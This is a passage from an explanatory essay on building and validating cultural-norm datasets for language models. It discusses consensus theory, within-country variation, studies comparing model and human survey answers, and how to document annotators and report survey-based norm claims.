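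Aunger's second objection is that agreement can be a poor guide to whether people share a cultural tradition. Hot-cold beliefs descend from ancient Greek medicine and have been taught for centuries, yet several studies found too little agreement about them to pass the consensus test. Boster and Weller also found that Americans, who had no explicit tradition of sorting foods into "hot" and "cold", did so as consistently as people who had one. The Americans apparently relied on how spicy a food was or how warm it is usually served.

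The second case is the bigger problem for dataset builders. A language model might invent a plausible rule for X, such as "guests should praise the cook before leaving". Four validators who had never heard of the rule might all accept it because it fits ideas about politeness shared by most of the world. The hot-cold case matters less because, whatever one calls a tradition that people disagree about, the failed test is a good reason not to publish one version of it under a country's name.

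Aunger proposes recording how beliefs vary among a group's members instead of seeking a single description of the group. He argues that researchers no longer need one value per society because they can now compare whole distributions. But this takes many more informants, and researchers favor small panels because they can seldom afford large ones.

### Models with several answer keys

Later versions of the theory relax its assumptions. Some allow for questions of unequal difficulty, answers on a scale, or respondents who favour one end of the scale. Others allow several answer keys. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, built a model that assigns each respondent to one of several groups, each with its own key, and estimates the number of groups from the data. The model also uses a neural network's numerical descriptions of the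 items, so it can predict a group's answer about an item that nobody has rated.

They applied the model to 40 datasets of ratings, most of them first impressions of computer-generated faces. The others covered jokes, leaders, risks and healthy foods. A single answer key was not the best fit for any dataset, although in 23 of them at least half the respondents belonged to one group. Allowing several keys raised the average share of variation the model explained from 33% to 41%.

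This is good evidence that a single answer key is often too simple, but not that every extra group is a separate culture. For the jokes, the model found 12 groups but explained 27% of the variation, no more than it did with one group. People's tastes in jokes and faces also probably vary more than their knowledge of rules. If the model found two groups among informants on table manners in X, the builder would still have to find out what the members of each group shared, such as region, age or religion.

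### Language models as informants

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Krishna Pothugunta and John Lalor used the theory to compare language models with people. They took 146 questions on 12 subjects from the World Values Survey (WVS) and chose five ethnically mixed countries, such as Peru and Malaysia, and five more uniform ones, such as Japan and Greece. They asked ten models to answer each question as someone from each country would, using six versions of the prompt, which gave 60 sets of answers per country.

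Pothugunta and Lalor then estimated one set of shared answers from the people and another from the models. They measured how often the two sets matched, and whether the first factor explained more of the variation among the models than among the people. A positive difference means that the models agreed with one another more than the people did. Here are four of the 12 subjects:

| Subject | Matching answers, mixed countries | Difference in agreement | Matching answers, uniform countries | Difference in agreement |
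|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% | +0.23 | 88% | +0.12 |
| Religious values | 100% | +0.17 | 80% | +0.18 |
| Science and technology | 36% | +0.20 | 48% | +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | −0.03 | 36% | −0.31 |

On corruption and religion, the models usually gave the shared human answer but agreed on it more than people do, which the paper calls consensus inflation. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another, but their shared answers mostly differed from the human ones. On well-being, they agreed less than people did. The models agreed more than people on 10 of the 12 subjects in the mixed countries and 8 of the 12 in the uniform ones.

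Many of these questions don't meet the theory's first assumption, because they have no shared answer for people to know. The questions on well-being ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine or shelter in the past year, and others ask whether the respondent belongs to a trade union or a sports club. If nearly everyone in Japan reports never going hungry, the first factor will be large because the respondents live in similar conditions. "Competence" on such questions measures how typical a person is. Pothugunta and Lalor themselves warn that a high score doesn't mean better cultural knowledge.

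A strict reading of the theory would therefore rule out most opinion surveys. But Weller (2007), in *Cultural consensus theory*, also describes an informal version, a set of procedures with fewer assumptions than the formal model. Pothugunta and Lalor's analysis, which correlates answers on ordered scales, is closer to this version. It works reasonably well as a measure of how similar people's answers are, as long as nobody reads the result as the correct answer for a country.

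Another problem with comparing agreement is that the people and the models answered different questions. Survey respondents answered about themselves, while the models were prompted to give the answer someone from the country would give. Sixty well-informed anthropologists given the models' question would probably agree with each other more than 60 citizens describing their own lives would. Part of the consensus inflation may therefore come from the wording. It would be fairer to ask people in each country how their compatriots would answer.

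The 60 sets of answers also come from far fewer than 60 independent informants. Ten models supplied six sets each, and five of those models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Models that share training text or design are likely to make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes count as knowledge under the theory.

The difference in group size matters less but biases the comparison in the same direction. National samples in the WVS usually include more than a thousand people. By chance, the first factor tends to explain more of the variation in a smaller group. With only two respondents, it explains at least half, whatever their answers. Pothugunta and Lalor adjusted the competence scores for group size but not the share of variation explained. The bias should be much smaller with 60 sets of answers than with two. It probably doesn't account for a difference as large as 0.23, but it could account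 for some of the small ones, such as 0.03 or 0.04. Repeating the analysis on random groups of 60 people from each survey would show how large the bias is.

### Four personas of one model

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, ran the single-factor test on panels of simulated people. They wanted to bring a model's answers to moral dilemmas closer to those of people in 20 countries. For each country, they wrote four personas based on WVS averages: a young adult, a middle-aged adult, an older adult and a general citizen. One language model answered as all four personas, choosing whom a car should spare in 310 crash scenarios.

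The panels passed in all 20 countries with both sizes of Qwen2.5 tested. The first factor was typically more than 22 times as large as the second, far above the usual threshold of three. For the smaller model, any two personas from the same country agreed on 95.2% of scenarios, which gives an average competence of about 0.95.

The personas were hardly independent, since the four American personas shared eight of the ten traits in their descriptions and differed only in national pride and moral strictness. The test can't distinguish agreement among people who learned the same rules from agreement among one model's answers to four nearly identical prompts. Dao-Sy and colleagues use it only to check that the personas don't split into unrelated caricatures, and they state that four personas don't represent everyone in a country.

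Their comparison with human answers shows that such a panel can be far from the population. On whether to spare the larger group, the average answer of the smaller model's four personas differed from people's preferences by a mean of 21.6 percentage points across the 20 countries. The researchers also tested their full method, which further adjusts the panel's answers, with the profile of a randomly chosen wrong country. With the smaller model, the correct profile brought the answers closer to people's preferences than the wrong one did in only 11 of the 20 countries.

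## How much people within one country differ

A few validators can represent a country only to the extent that people there resemble one another. Psychologists and management researchers have measured this resemblance for decades, mostly with surveys of values. They split the variation in people's answers into differences between countries' averages and differences among people within each country.

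### Splitting the variation

The usual measure of variation is the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. If σ²_B is the variance between countries' averages and σ²_W is the variance among people within a country, the share that country explains is

b = σ²_B / (σ²_B + σ²_W)

The share is 1 if people in each country all agree but countries differ, and 0 if every country has the same average.

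The best-known national culture scores come from psychologist Geert Hofstede's survey of information technology employees, published in 1980. Researchers still use them, although Hofstede acknowledged that country explained only 4.2% of the variance in the answers. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework, which covers acceptance of unequal power, individualism, a preference for competition over care, and unease about uncertainty. About 80% of the variation lay within countries. Country explained between 16% and 21%, according to Quartz's *Why you shouldn’t identify your colleagues with their home country*. Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, social classes, and free or oppressed societies than of countries.

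The 80% describes variance among sample averages, which vary much less than individuals do. Suppose country explains 4.2% of the variance among individuals, as in Hofstede's data, and every study surveys 100 randomly chosen adults. Averaging divides the variance within countries by 100, from 0.958 to 0.00958, so country would explain 0.042/(0.042 + 0.00958), or about 81%, of the variance among the averages. Taras and colleagues found that country explained about a quarter of that share, so samples from the same country must have differed far more than random samples would.

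One reason is that the studies surveyed different kinds of people, such as students in one and managers in another, sometimes decades apart. Taras and colleagues also merged countries into regions when data were scarce, which raised the figure because a difference between Egypt and Iraq, for example, counts as variation within a single Arab unit. Still, the result is another reason not to recruit a whole panel from one occupation.

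Hofstede's 4.2%, by contrast, understates how much country explains, because it describes answers to single survey questions. Those answers contain a lot of noise from misreadings, moods and arbitrary choices between neighbouring options. If half the variance in the answers is noise, country explains 8.4% of the variance in people's real attitudes. The right figure for individuals probably lies between Hofstede's and the one from the 558 studies, and it varies from one value to another.

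Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined that variation with three sets of data:

| Survey | Countries | People | Kind of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 67 | 41,968 | Students and teachers |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | 19, all European | 42,359 | Representative |
| World Values Survey | 62 | 84,887 | Representative |

They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity values, which concern obeying rules and not upsetting others, showed a pattern that would make them suitable for measuring culture as something its members share. Table manners are closer to conformity than to autonomy, so a person's country may predict their table manners better than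 it predicts most of their values. This is only weak evidence, because a person can know a rule about refusing food without caring much about conformity.

Low figures for country could also result from how people answer surveys. Someone in country X who defers to elders more than most people in country Y may still choose "average" because everyone nearby is just as deferential. This *reference-group effect* would hide a real difference between the two countries. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect and for national habits in using the answer scale, and ruled out both as explanations for their results.

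### Comparing two strangers

Suppose differences between countries account for 15% of the variance on a scale of deference to elders. If the total variance is 1, the standard deviation is √0.15 ≈ 0.39 between countries and √0.85 ≈ 0.92 within them. Suppose also that the average in country X is 0.39, or one between-country standard deviation, above the average in country Y. That gap is ordinary, since two randomly chosen countries differ by about 1.1 between-country standard deviations on average.

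Now draw one person at random from each country. The expected difference between them is 0.39, but the standard deviation of that difference is √(0.85 + 0.85) = 1.30. If scores follow a bell curve, the person from X scores higher only 62% of the time. The general formula is

P = Φ(g√b / √(2(1 − b)))

where g is the gap in between-country standard deviations and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

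| Variance explained by country | Person from X scores higher, gap of 1 | Person from X scores higher, gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 56% | 62% |
| 15% | 62% | 72% |
| 20% | 64% | 76% |
| 30% | 68% | 82% |

An assistant that assumes a user from X is more deferential than a colleague from Y will therefore be wrong in 38% of such pairs, even though it has the national averages exactly right. Treating a group's average as a fact about its members is an *ecological fallacy*. Hofstede stressed to critics that the national scores are suitable only for comparing nations.

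The fallacy also applies to relationships between traits. Suppose 80% of adults in X pray daily and 60% approve of the double refusal, while in Y 20% pray daily and 30% approve. Approval is higher in X, where more people pray daily, but within each country it could be just as common among people who pray daily as among people who don't. Knowing that a user from X prays daily would then not help an assistant predict the user's view of the double refusal.

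### What a country label can still predict

The same numbers give a much clearer result for groups. If researchers average the scores of 50 random people from each country, X's average will be higher 98% of the time. In two national surveys of 1,000 people each, the gap would be more than nine times its standard error, too large to reasonably attribute to chance. A health ministry planning a campaign for all of X may need only the average.

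There are also good reasons to expect national differences. Taras and colleagues, who criticise treating countries as cultures, note that school systems, political institutions and media tend to follow national borders, and that travel across borders was slow and expensive for most of history. They limit their conclusion to the kind of values Hofstede measured, and write that country may even be the best available grouping for language, customs or artefacts. Most entries in a dataset of cultural norms are about customs.

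How much country explains depends heavily on the question, which a measure borrowed from population genetics shows well. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, adapted the *fixation index*, which biologists use to measure how far two populations differ in their genes. They treated each survey question as a gene and each answer as a variant of it. For a yes-or-no question, the index is

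F = (H_T − H_G) / H_T

Here H_T is the chance that two people drawn from both countries together give different answers, and H_G is the same chance for two people from one country. Suppose two-thirds of people in X say yes and two-thirds in Y say no. Two people from the same country differ 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 44.4% of the time, and two people from the combined population differ 50% of the time. The index is therefore (0.5 − 0.444)/0.5 = 0.11. The table gives the results for other splits between two countries of equal size:

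| Say yes in X | Say yes in Y | Fixation index |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 67% | 33% | 0.11 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 |

In the second row, 89% of the variation lies within countries, yet the majorities in X and Y are on opposite sides. A visitor who wants to please most hosts should behave differently in X than in Y. National differences can therefore matter even when country accounts for a small share of the variation.

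The fourth row is closer to a recognised rule. If 95% of adults in X and 5% in Y know the double refusal as the rule, country explains 81% of the variation in who knows it. The low shares of variation that country explains in surveys of values, which mostly ask about private approval, don't apply to rules like this one.

Muthukrishna and colleagues applied the index to World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries with about 85% of the world's population. The index takes account of how widely answers are spread, which a comparison of averages does not. Brazil and Turkey score almost the same on Hofstede's scale of individualism (38 and 37), but beliefs and values vary more in Brazil. The researchers also compared regions within countries and found the United States relatively homogeneous. American developers may therefore underestimate regional differences elsewhere if they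 judge by their own country.

### The case against bounded cultures

Anthropologists have also objected to treating a culture as uniform, for reasons that don't depend on survey statistics. In *Intra-Cultural Diversity*, Pertti and Gretel Pelto (1975) criticised colleagues for describing communities as if all their members held the same beliefs. They argued that anthropologists should study how members differ instead of dismissing the differences as noise.

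In *Writing Against Culture* (1991), Lila Abu-Lughod objected to generalising about cultures. She had lived with a Bedouin community in Egypt, and argued that sentences about what "the Bedouin" do make people look more alike, more consistent and more foreign to the reader than they are, and make their customs look timeless. She recommended writing about particular people, the choices they make and the arguments they have.

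Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson (1992), in *Beyond "Culture"*, questioned the idea that each culture has its own territory. This idea doesn't fit migrants, people in borderlands or people in former colonies. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which the British created in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. They add that in some regions people on both sides of a border have virtually the same culture, while people on the same side differ.

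These arguments are strong against a dataset entry that reads only "In Nigeria, guests do such-and-such." They also apply to the obvious fix of replacing the country with smaller units. Researchers have published separate scores for the German, French and Italian parts of Switzerland, for instance, but Taras and colleagues complain that such reports often leave out how much people within each region differ. They point out that the culture in a company's basement mailroom may be very different from that in the executive suite upstairs, so no division by region could capture all such differences.

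These arguments have less force against a claim that includes a count. "In a 2026 survey, 95% of adults in X named double refusal as the rule" doesn't suggest that people in X all think alike or that the custom is ancient, and it leaves open whether people across the border would say the same. Without any general statements, researchers could not advise a visitor on what to expect at a dinner. Researchers can check the Peltos' objection case by case, for example with the single-factor test from cultural consensus theory. Abu-Lughod's is harder to settle with data because it also concerns what readers take from a general statement, even when its number is accurate.

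### Whether models can represent subgroups

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, 2025) gives two reasons to expect models to misrepresent demographic groups. People seldom state their identity when they write online, so a model that answers as a member of a group may draw on what outsiders have written about that group. Training also rewards the most likely answer, which narrows the range of answers the model gives. The researchers compared four models with people in studies of 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities, and found both problems. Other researchers have measured the same kind of narrowing after fine-tuning.

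Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such problems in answers about religion. They compared five models or model families with Pew Research Center surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. They report that the models match public opinion well on broad social issues but consistently fail on religion, especially for minorities. Their scores, on which 100% is a perfect match, support a weaker claim:

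| Subject of the question | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Other non-religious subjects | 92.8% | 89.5% |
| Demographics, such as age or income | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Religion | 90.2% | 89.9% |

Shankar and colleagues describe religion as the lowest-scoring category, but GPT-4o mini scored lower on demographics and Gemini scored lower on other non-religious subjects. Their headline gap of about five points is between religious and "non-religious" questions, but the scores they report for non-religious questions are identical to those for government and politics alone. On Jensen-Shannon divergence, GPT-4o mini did about as well on religion as on other subjects, and Gemini did slightly better on religion. The researchers sorted questions by keyword, so a question about prayer counted as religious only if it contained the word "religion"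 or "religious".

The results for minorities don't come from the surveys. They come from IndiBias, a test in which a model reads a positive and a negative scenario about an Indian religious group and picks the more plausible one. Shankar and colleagues turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and subtracted each group's rating for positive scenarios from its rating for negative ones. A positive result means that GPT-4o mini leaned towards the negative scenarios:

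| Group | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
| Shia Muslims | +28.9 |
| Sunni Muslims | +23.3 |
| Jains | +16.8 |
| Parsis | +16.5 |
| Christians | −5.0 |
| Sikhs | −9.3 |
| Hindus | −13.0 |

Sikhs and Christians are also minorities in India, so minority status alone doesn't explain the pattern. The differences are also modest. In chess, a 29-point rating lead gives a player an expected score of only 54%. The test is reasonable evidence of bias against some groups, including Muslims. But it can't show whether the model's opinions match those of Shia or Sunni respondents, because it doesn't compare them with those respondents' survey answers.

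Gemma 3 12B matched Sri Lankan opinion more closely when it answered questions in Sinhala instead of English, with its divergence from Sri Lankans' answers falling from 0.47 to 0.32. However, most Sri Lankans speak Sinhala, so a closer match to the national distribution could leave the Tamil-speaking minority as poorly represented as before.

### How far a norm extends

A model has to know whom a norm covers to apply it correctly. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell norms that bind everyone from norms that belong to one country. It has 975 universal norms, such as the ban on torture, and 2,348 specific ones from 49 countries, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice. Three annotators reviewed each candidate norm, and the researchers kept it if at least two confirmed the proposed label.

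This rule removed 1,022 of 4,345 candidates. Many of the discarded norms that the researchers inspected concerned hospitality, respect for family or religious diets, where a local custom expresses a widely held value. The double refusal could easily have been among them. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases where it is hardest to judge how widely a norm holds.

Six of the 21 models labelled at least 97% of the norms correctly, but accuracy at labelling did not predict how models handled false claims. The researchers had GPT-5.5 write statements that misstated where a norm applied, then asked each model whether the statement was accurate. GPT-5.4 accepted the error, or added a new one, in 4.2% of cases when a statement presented a local norm as universal. It did so in 52.0% of cases when a statement presented a universal norm as local, and in 52.7% when a statement moved a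 local norm to another country in the same region. Claude Opus 4.7 had similar rates for the same three errors, at 5.1%, 47.6% and 51.4%.

The two high figures probably overstate the problem, because some of the "false" statements may be true. Neighbouring countries share many customs, so a norm reported from Morocco may also hold in Egypt. A statement that people in one country condemn torture is accurate even though people elsewhere condemn it too. It is false only if it implies that the norm is unique to that country. Human annotators checked a sample of GPT-5.5's verdicts but didn't take this part of the test themselves, so there is no human score to compare with the models'.

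ScopeBench also tests models only at the level of countries, although the survey that collected new norms asked contributors whether they belonged to their country's mainstream culture or to an ethnic or regional subculture. Indonesia has 388 norms, more than any other country. A model could correctly attribute all of them to Indonesia without knowing which ones hold only in Java or only among Muslims.

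### When a person disagrees with the norm

Borah and colleagues studied disagreement within countries more directly. They asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about 63 scenes in which a local norm conflicts with someone's preference. Participants said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. The country where a scene was set was the strongest predictor of whether they chose the norm over the preference, while age and gender had no significant effect.

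People agreed least about scenes set in their own country, probably because they know the exceptions at home and rely on a simpler picture of other countries. If so, foreign validators might agree with each other more than local ones do, and high agreement can be a sign that validators don't know the culture well.

Group size could also have affected this result. Borah and colleagues measured agreement as the share of participants who chose the more popular option, and small groups inflate that share. When three people choose between two options, the majority is always at least 67%. If opinion is evenly split, the majority share will average 75% in groups of three and about 66% in groups of seven. The 4,098 judgments average only six or seven for each combination of scene, question and participants' country, so the comparison is fair only if groups judging scenes from their own country were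 similar in size to groups judging scenes from elsewhere.

The models' answers did not reliably show which scenes divided people. Borah and colleagues had each model answer as people of different countries, ages and genders, and checked whether its answers varied most on the scenes where human answers did. The highest correlation between model and human variation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. The other models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models. Telling a model whom to imitate also did not consistently bring its rate of choosing the preference closer to the human rate. The average error fell from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen but rose from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek.

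In the larger benchmark, Llama and GPT-5.4-mini often let a preference override the norm, while Mistral almost always chose the norm, even when both people in the scene preferred to ignore it. On average, the models gave preferences more weight in Western and Latin American settings than in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. An Indian user who asks whether to start eating before the host may therefore get stricter advice than a Brazilian user with a similar question. Yet the Indian participants, like the Brazilians, were more willing to follow their own preference than to call it socially appropriate.

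The models were also strictest when the person in the scene came from the same country as the host, which is where the human participants had disagreed most about whether to follow the country's norms. The models were more lenient towards foreigners, which is reasonable when a guest doesn't know a rule.

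## Reporting who was asked and how far they differed

Researchers who build cultural datasets usually know that their data have limits, and they describe these near the end of the paper. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, coded such statements in 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024. They picked the papers to illustrate the field, so the shares are not estimates for all such work:

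| Limitation the authors stated | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The data cover too few cultures | 40% |
| The chosen stand-in for culture, such as nationality or food, is inadequate | 37% |
| The groups are too coarse to show variation within them | 28% |
| The data may contain or spread stereotypes | 14% |
| Culture changes but the data don't | 12% |

Authors less often raised doubts about the people who supplied the answers. Only three of the 57 papers (5%) are coded as warning that individuals' values may not be those of their culture. Another three raise concerns about annotators, and three more about crowdsourced data. CASA and NormAd, both in the sample, have none of these codes. The numbers are low partly because some papers tested models on existing surveys and so hired no annotators. Still, authors seem more willing to admit that a dataset leaves out countries than that a few people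 can't represent the countries it includes.

An abstract may not reflect a limitation stated on the last page, and many readers see only the abstract. Zhou and colleagues did not compare abstracts with stated limitations, but dataset papers handle this differently. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports feedback on language models from 1,500 people, and its abstract calls only the British and American samples "census-representative". *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment in its abstract as the most representative multilingual dataset of people's preferences between models' replies. In a footnote, Zhang, Milli and colleagues explain that they avoid the word "representative" for the dataset's balanced subsets, which they balanced only on age, gender and ethnicity.

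The third dataset, Re³Culture, covers values in four Asian countries. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) list "representative communities" among its features in the abstract of *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, but write in the methods section that they do not claim to reproduce national populations exactly. A developer who read only the abstract could easily think they make that claim.

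### What to write down

Researchers have proposed standard forms for documenting a dataset. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed *data statements* for language data in 2018. A data statement records why the builders chose the texts, which variety of a language they contain, who the speakers and annotators were, and in what situation people produced the text. *Datasheets*, from Timnit Gebru and colleagues, work for any kind of dataset and cover its purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, intended uses, distribution and maintenance. *CrowdWorkSheets*, which Mark Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, focus on annotation, including how the builders worded the task, chose and paid the annotators, picked a platform and dealt with disagreement.

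The data statement that Kirk and colleagues completed for PRISM shows how useful such a form can be. It reports that participants worked through Prolific, an online platform, for £9 an hour, that 99% of the text is in English, and that the sample leans white, Western and educated. It also reports that 94% of the people in the "Middle East" group are from Israel, so readers can tell that a chart of Middle Eastern preferences from this dataset mostly shows Israeli ones.

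Nobody designed these forms specifically for cultural norms. A builder could complete one without making clear whether validators gave their own opinions or reported a rule that others recognise. Here is what a fuller record might look like for an invented panel in country X:

| Field | Example | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults living in X | Whom the claim is about |
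| Recruitment | University mailing list, March 2026 | Who had no chance of taking part |
| Region | Capital 3, elsewhere 0 | Whether local customs could pass as national ones |
| Age and education | 24 to 29, all graduates | Whether older or less educated people had a say |
| Class and religion | Professional families, majority religion | Which households the panel knows |
| Question | "What do people here expect a guest to do when the host first offers food?" | Whether the answers concern behaviour, approval or a recognised rule |
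| Individual answers | Three people named double refusal, each with a comment | Where and why people disagreed |
| Rejected items | 40 of 200, with a list | Whether the panel was willing to say no |

Builders can most easily lose the information in the last two rows, because a finished dataset normally contains one label for each item that was kept. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend documenting annotators' reasons and repeating the annotation over time, so that users can see views change. All of this information fits on one page for a panel of three annotators.

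### Datasets that ask more people

Several projects have asked far more than three people or used methods that show disagreement. BLEnD (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. CulturalBench (2024) contains human-written questions about 45 regions, and five annotators checked each question.

| Dataset | People | How the researchers found them |
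|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Prolific, with samples matched to the census in Britain and the US only |
| Community Alignment, survey | 15,000, an average of 3,000 in each of five countries | The polling firm YouGov, matched on age, gender, education and region (and race in the US) |
| Community Alignment, dataset | 3,603 in the same five countries, including 2,215 in balanced subsets | A data-labelling platform |
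| Re³Culture | More than 150 in each of four countries | Local annotation companies |
| *BLEnD* | A small panel in each of 16 places | Local annotators |
| CulturalBench | Five per question | Independent annotators |

None of these is a probability sample. YouGov's respondents sign up to take surveys, and Prolific's workers choose their tasks, so nobody knows each adult's chance of selection. Matching on age and education removes some of the resulting bias, but a 60-year-old villager who takes online surveys may differ from one who has never used the internet, even if they match on every trait used.

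The sample can affect which model people choose. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by letting random groups of PRISM participants pick their favourite of 21 models, then checking how well it suited everyone else. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that others rated poorly, and groups of only American men made worse choices for everyone else. Compared with a representative 100, groups of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better but non-white Americans less well, a loss that an overall average would have hidden.

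Even a large sample can miss a view if the question leaves it out. In the YouGov survey, Zhang and colleagues offered people four replies to everyday requests, including replies selected to express contrasting values. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when the team had 21 models answer the same requests in English, the answers covered only 41% of people's preferences. On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary replies included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model for four replies with "diverse values" raised this to 60%. The same problem arises when validators, however many there are, can only accept or reject norms drafted by a language model.

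PRISM and Community Alignment also measure preferences between replies rather than norms, and people can prefer a reply because it is clear or accurate. Yao and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons in PRISM participants' written feedback on conversations about values or controversial subjects. Of this feedback, 11.4% mentioned agreement with the participant's values and 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Values probably mattered more often than this, because people don't write down every reason. Even so, 3,000 preferences between replies can't show how many people recognise a rule about refusing food.

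*BLEnD* is closer to that question and, unlike a yes-or-no check, lets people give different answers. On average, 3.50 annotators gave the most common answer in South Korea and 2.78 did in Nigeria, which would be 70% and 56% of a panel of five. The average also varies by subject, and in Spain it was 3.57 for sport and 2.99 for food.

Lower agreement doesn't always mean that people dispute a norm. Five people asked to name a popular snack can give five good answers. If they were asked what a guest does when the host first offers food, five different answers would be a reason not to publish any of them as the rule. Dataset builders therefore need to publish the answers as well as the number of people who agreed.

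### Personal values and community expectations

Yao and colleagues designed Re³Culture to test how the choice of people and questions affects how a dataset portrays a culture. They recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. To decide who belonged to a culture, they considered nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and how people described themselves, rather than relying on a single criterion such as surname. They also sought a range of ages and genders and, depending on the country, of regions or ethnic groups.

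The researchers asked each participant to give their own view and to report what their community recognises or expects, even if they disagreed with it. The second instruction comes close to asking for a recognised rule. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same, so readers can't be sure what a dataset's answers mean without knowing which kind it collected. When the researchers had language models simulate members of these communities, the results were nearly always closer to the perceived expectations than to people's own values.

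Restricting the sample to one demographic group also changed the results. On a standard values questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups within a country was 0.306 on the paper's measure, nearly as large as the 0.354 between countries. Some of the within-country difference is due to chance, because small groups give noisier averages. If 150 people are divided into five groups of 30, the chance error in each group's average is about 2.2 times that of the full sample. But the researchers also drew random groups from each country, and these resembled the full sample more closely than the demographic groups did, so chance alone doesn't explain the differences.

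Re³Culture is less suitable for measuring how much countries differ in ordinary life, because participants answered only questions about situations that they rated at least 4 for importance, distinctiveness and plausibility. A participant who thought neighbouring countries also expect guests to refuse food would probably have skipped a question about it. This selection suits the researchers' aim of finding situations that reveal cultural values, but it leaves out much of what countries share.

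### Rewriting the entry

Suppose a dataset contains this entry:

*In country X, guests refuse food twice.*

The evidence is that three graduates in the capital all named double refusal when asked what people expect of a guest. An accurate entry would be:

*In March 2026, three graduates in X's capital, aged 24 to 29, all said that people in X expect a guest to refuse food twice.*

This version reports an expectation, because nobody counted what guests do. It also gives no percentage, because even the weak lower bound of 37% for three matching answers assumes a random sample, and these three answers came from a mailing list.

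Now suppose that researchers ask 200 adults the same question and 140 name double refusal. They use a *stratified sample*, which means that they divide the population into groups, called strata, and draw people at random from each. In X, 40% of adults live in towns and 60% in the countryside, so they draw 80 people from towns and 120 from the countryside. The estimate is 140/200 = 70%, and the usual approximate 95% interval is

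p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/200) = 0.70 ± 0.064

or about 64% to 76%. The formula is for a simple random sample. Stratifying in proportion to the population usually makes the interval slightly narrower, so it is a safe approximation here. The entry can now be:

*In a 2026 survey of 200 randomly chosen adults in X, 70% said that people there expect a guest to refuse food twice (95% interval: 64% to 76%).*

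The strata can reveal a difference that the total hides:

| | Named double refusal | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 72 of 80 | 90% | 83% to 97% |
| Countryside | 68 of 120 | 57% | 48% to 66% |
| All | 140 of 200 | 70% | 64% to 76% |

The rule is well established in towns, but based on the survey, it's possible that only a minority of people in the countryside recognise it. The second row is more useful than the third to someone visiting a village.

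The count of 140 out of 200 isn't enough to estimate how many people in the population would name the rule unless the report also says how the sample was drawn. If the researchers had instead interviewed 100 people in each stratum, with 90 naming the rule in towns and 50 in the countryside, the total would still be 140. But townspeople would make up half the sample but only 40% of the population, so the correct estimate would be 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%.

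The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for people who refuse to take part. If the researchers approached 400 adults and half declined, the true share among all 400 could be anywhere from 35%, if none of those who declined would have named the rule, to 85%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the response rate belongs in the entry's record.

### Matching the panel to the claim

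A builder should decide what an entry will claim before deciding whom to ask:

| Claim | Whom to ask | How many | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entry contains no obvious error | Insiders who differ in region, religion, age and class | 3 to 5 | Who checked it and any objections |
| People in X share this rule | Insiders from each main group, who answer many open questions on the subject | About 25, with at least four from each group | The rule, the result of the consensus test and the exceptions |
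| A given share of people in X recognise, approve of or follow the rule | A probability sample | About 100 for a margin of 10 points, or 400 for 5 points | The share, its interval and the wording of the question |

The numbers in the second row are a rule of thumb. Twenty-five informants are enough for the consensus test even if they know only half the answers, and four are the fewest that allow any check of its assumptions. The numbers in the third row come from the formula for the interval, assuming opinion is evenly split, and apply to each group the builder wants to report separately. A survey that needs a margin of 5 points in both the towns and the countryside therefore needs about 800 people.

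The meaning of a "no" depends on why people were asked. When they are screening entries for errors, one well-explained objection is enough to hold an entry back. When the aim is to describe a shared rule, a few scattered objections may be mistakes, but objections that all come from one region may mean that region has its own rule. When the aim is to estimate prevalence, a "no" is one of the answers to count. Dataset builders who take a majority vote in all three cases discard the useful objections in the first and the regional pattern in the second.

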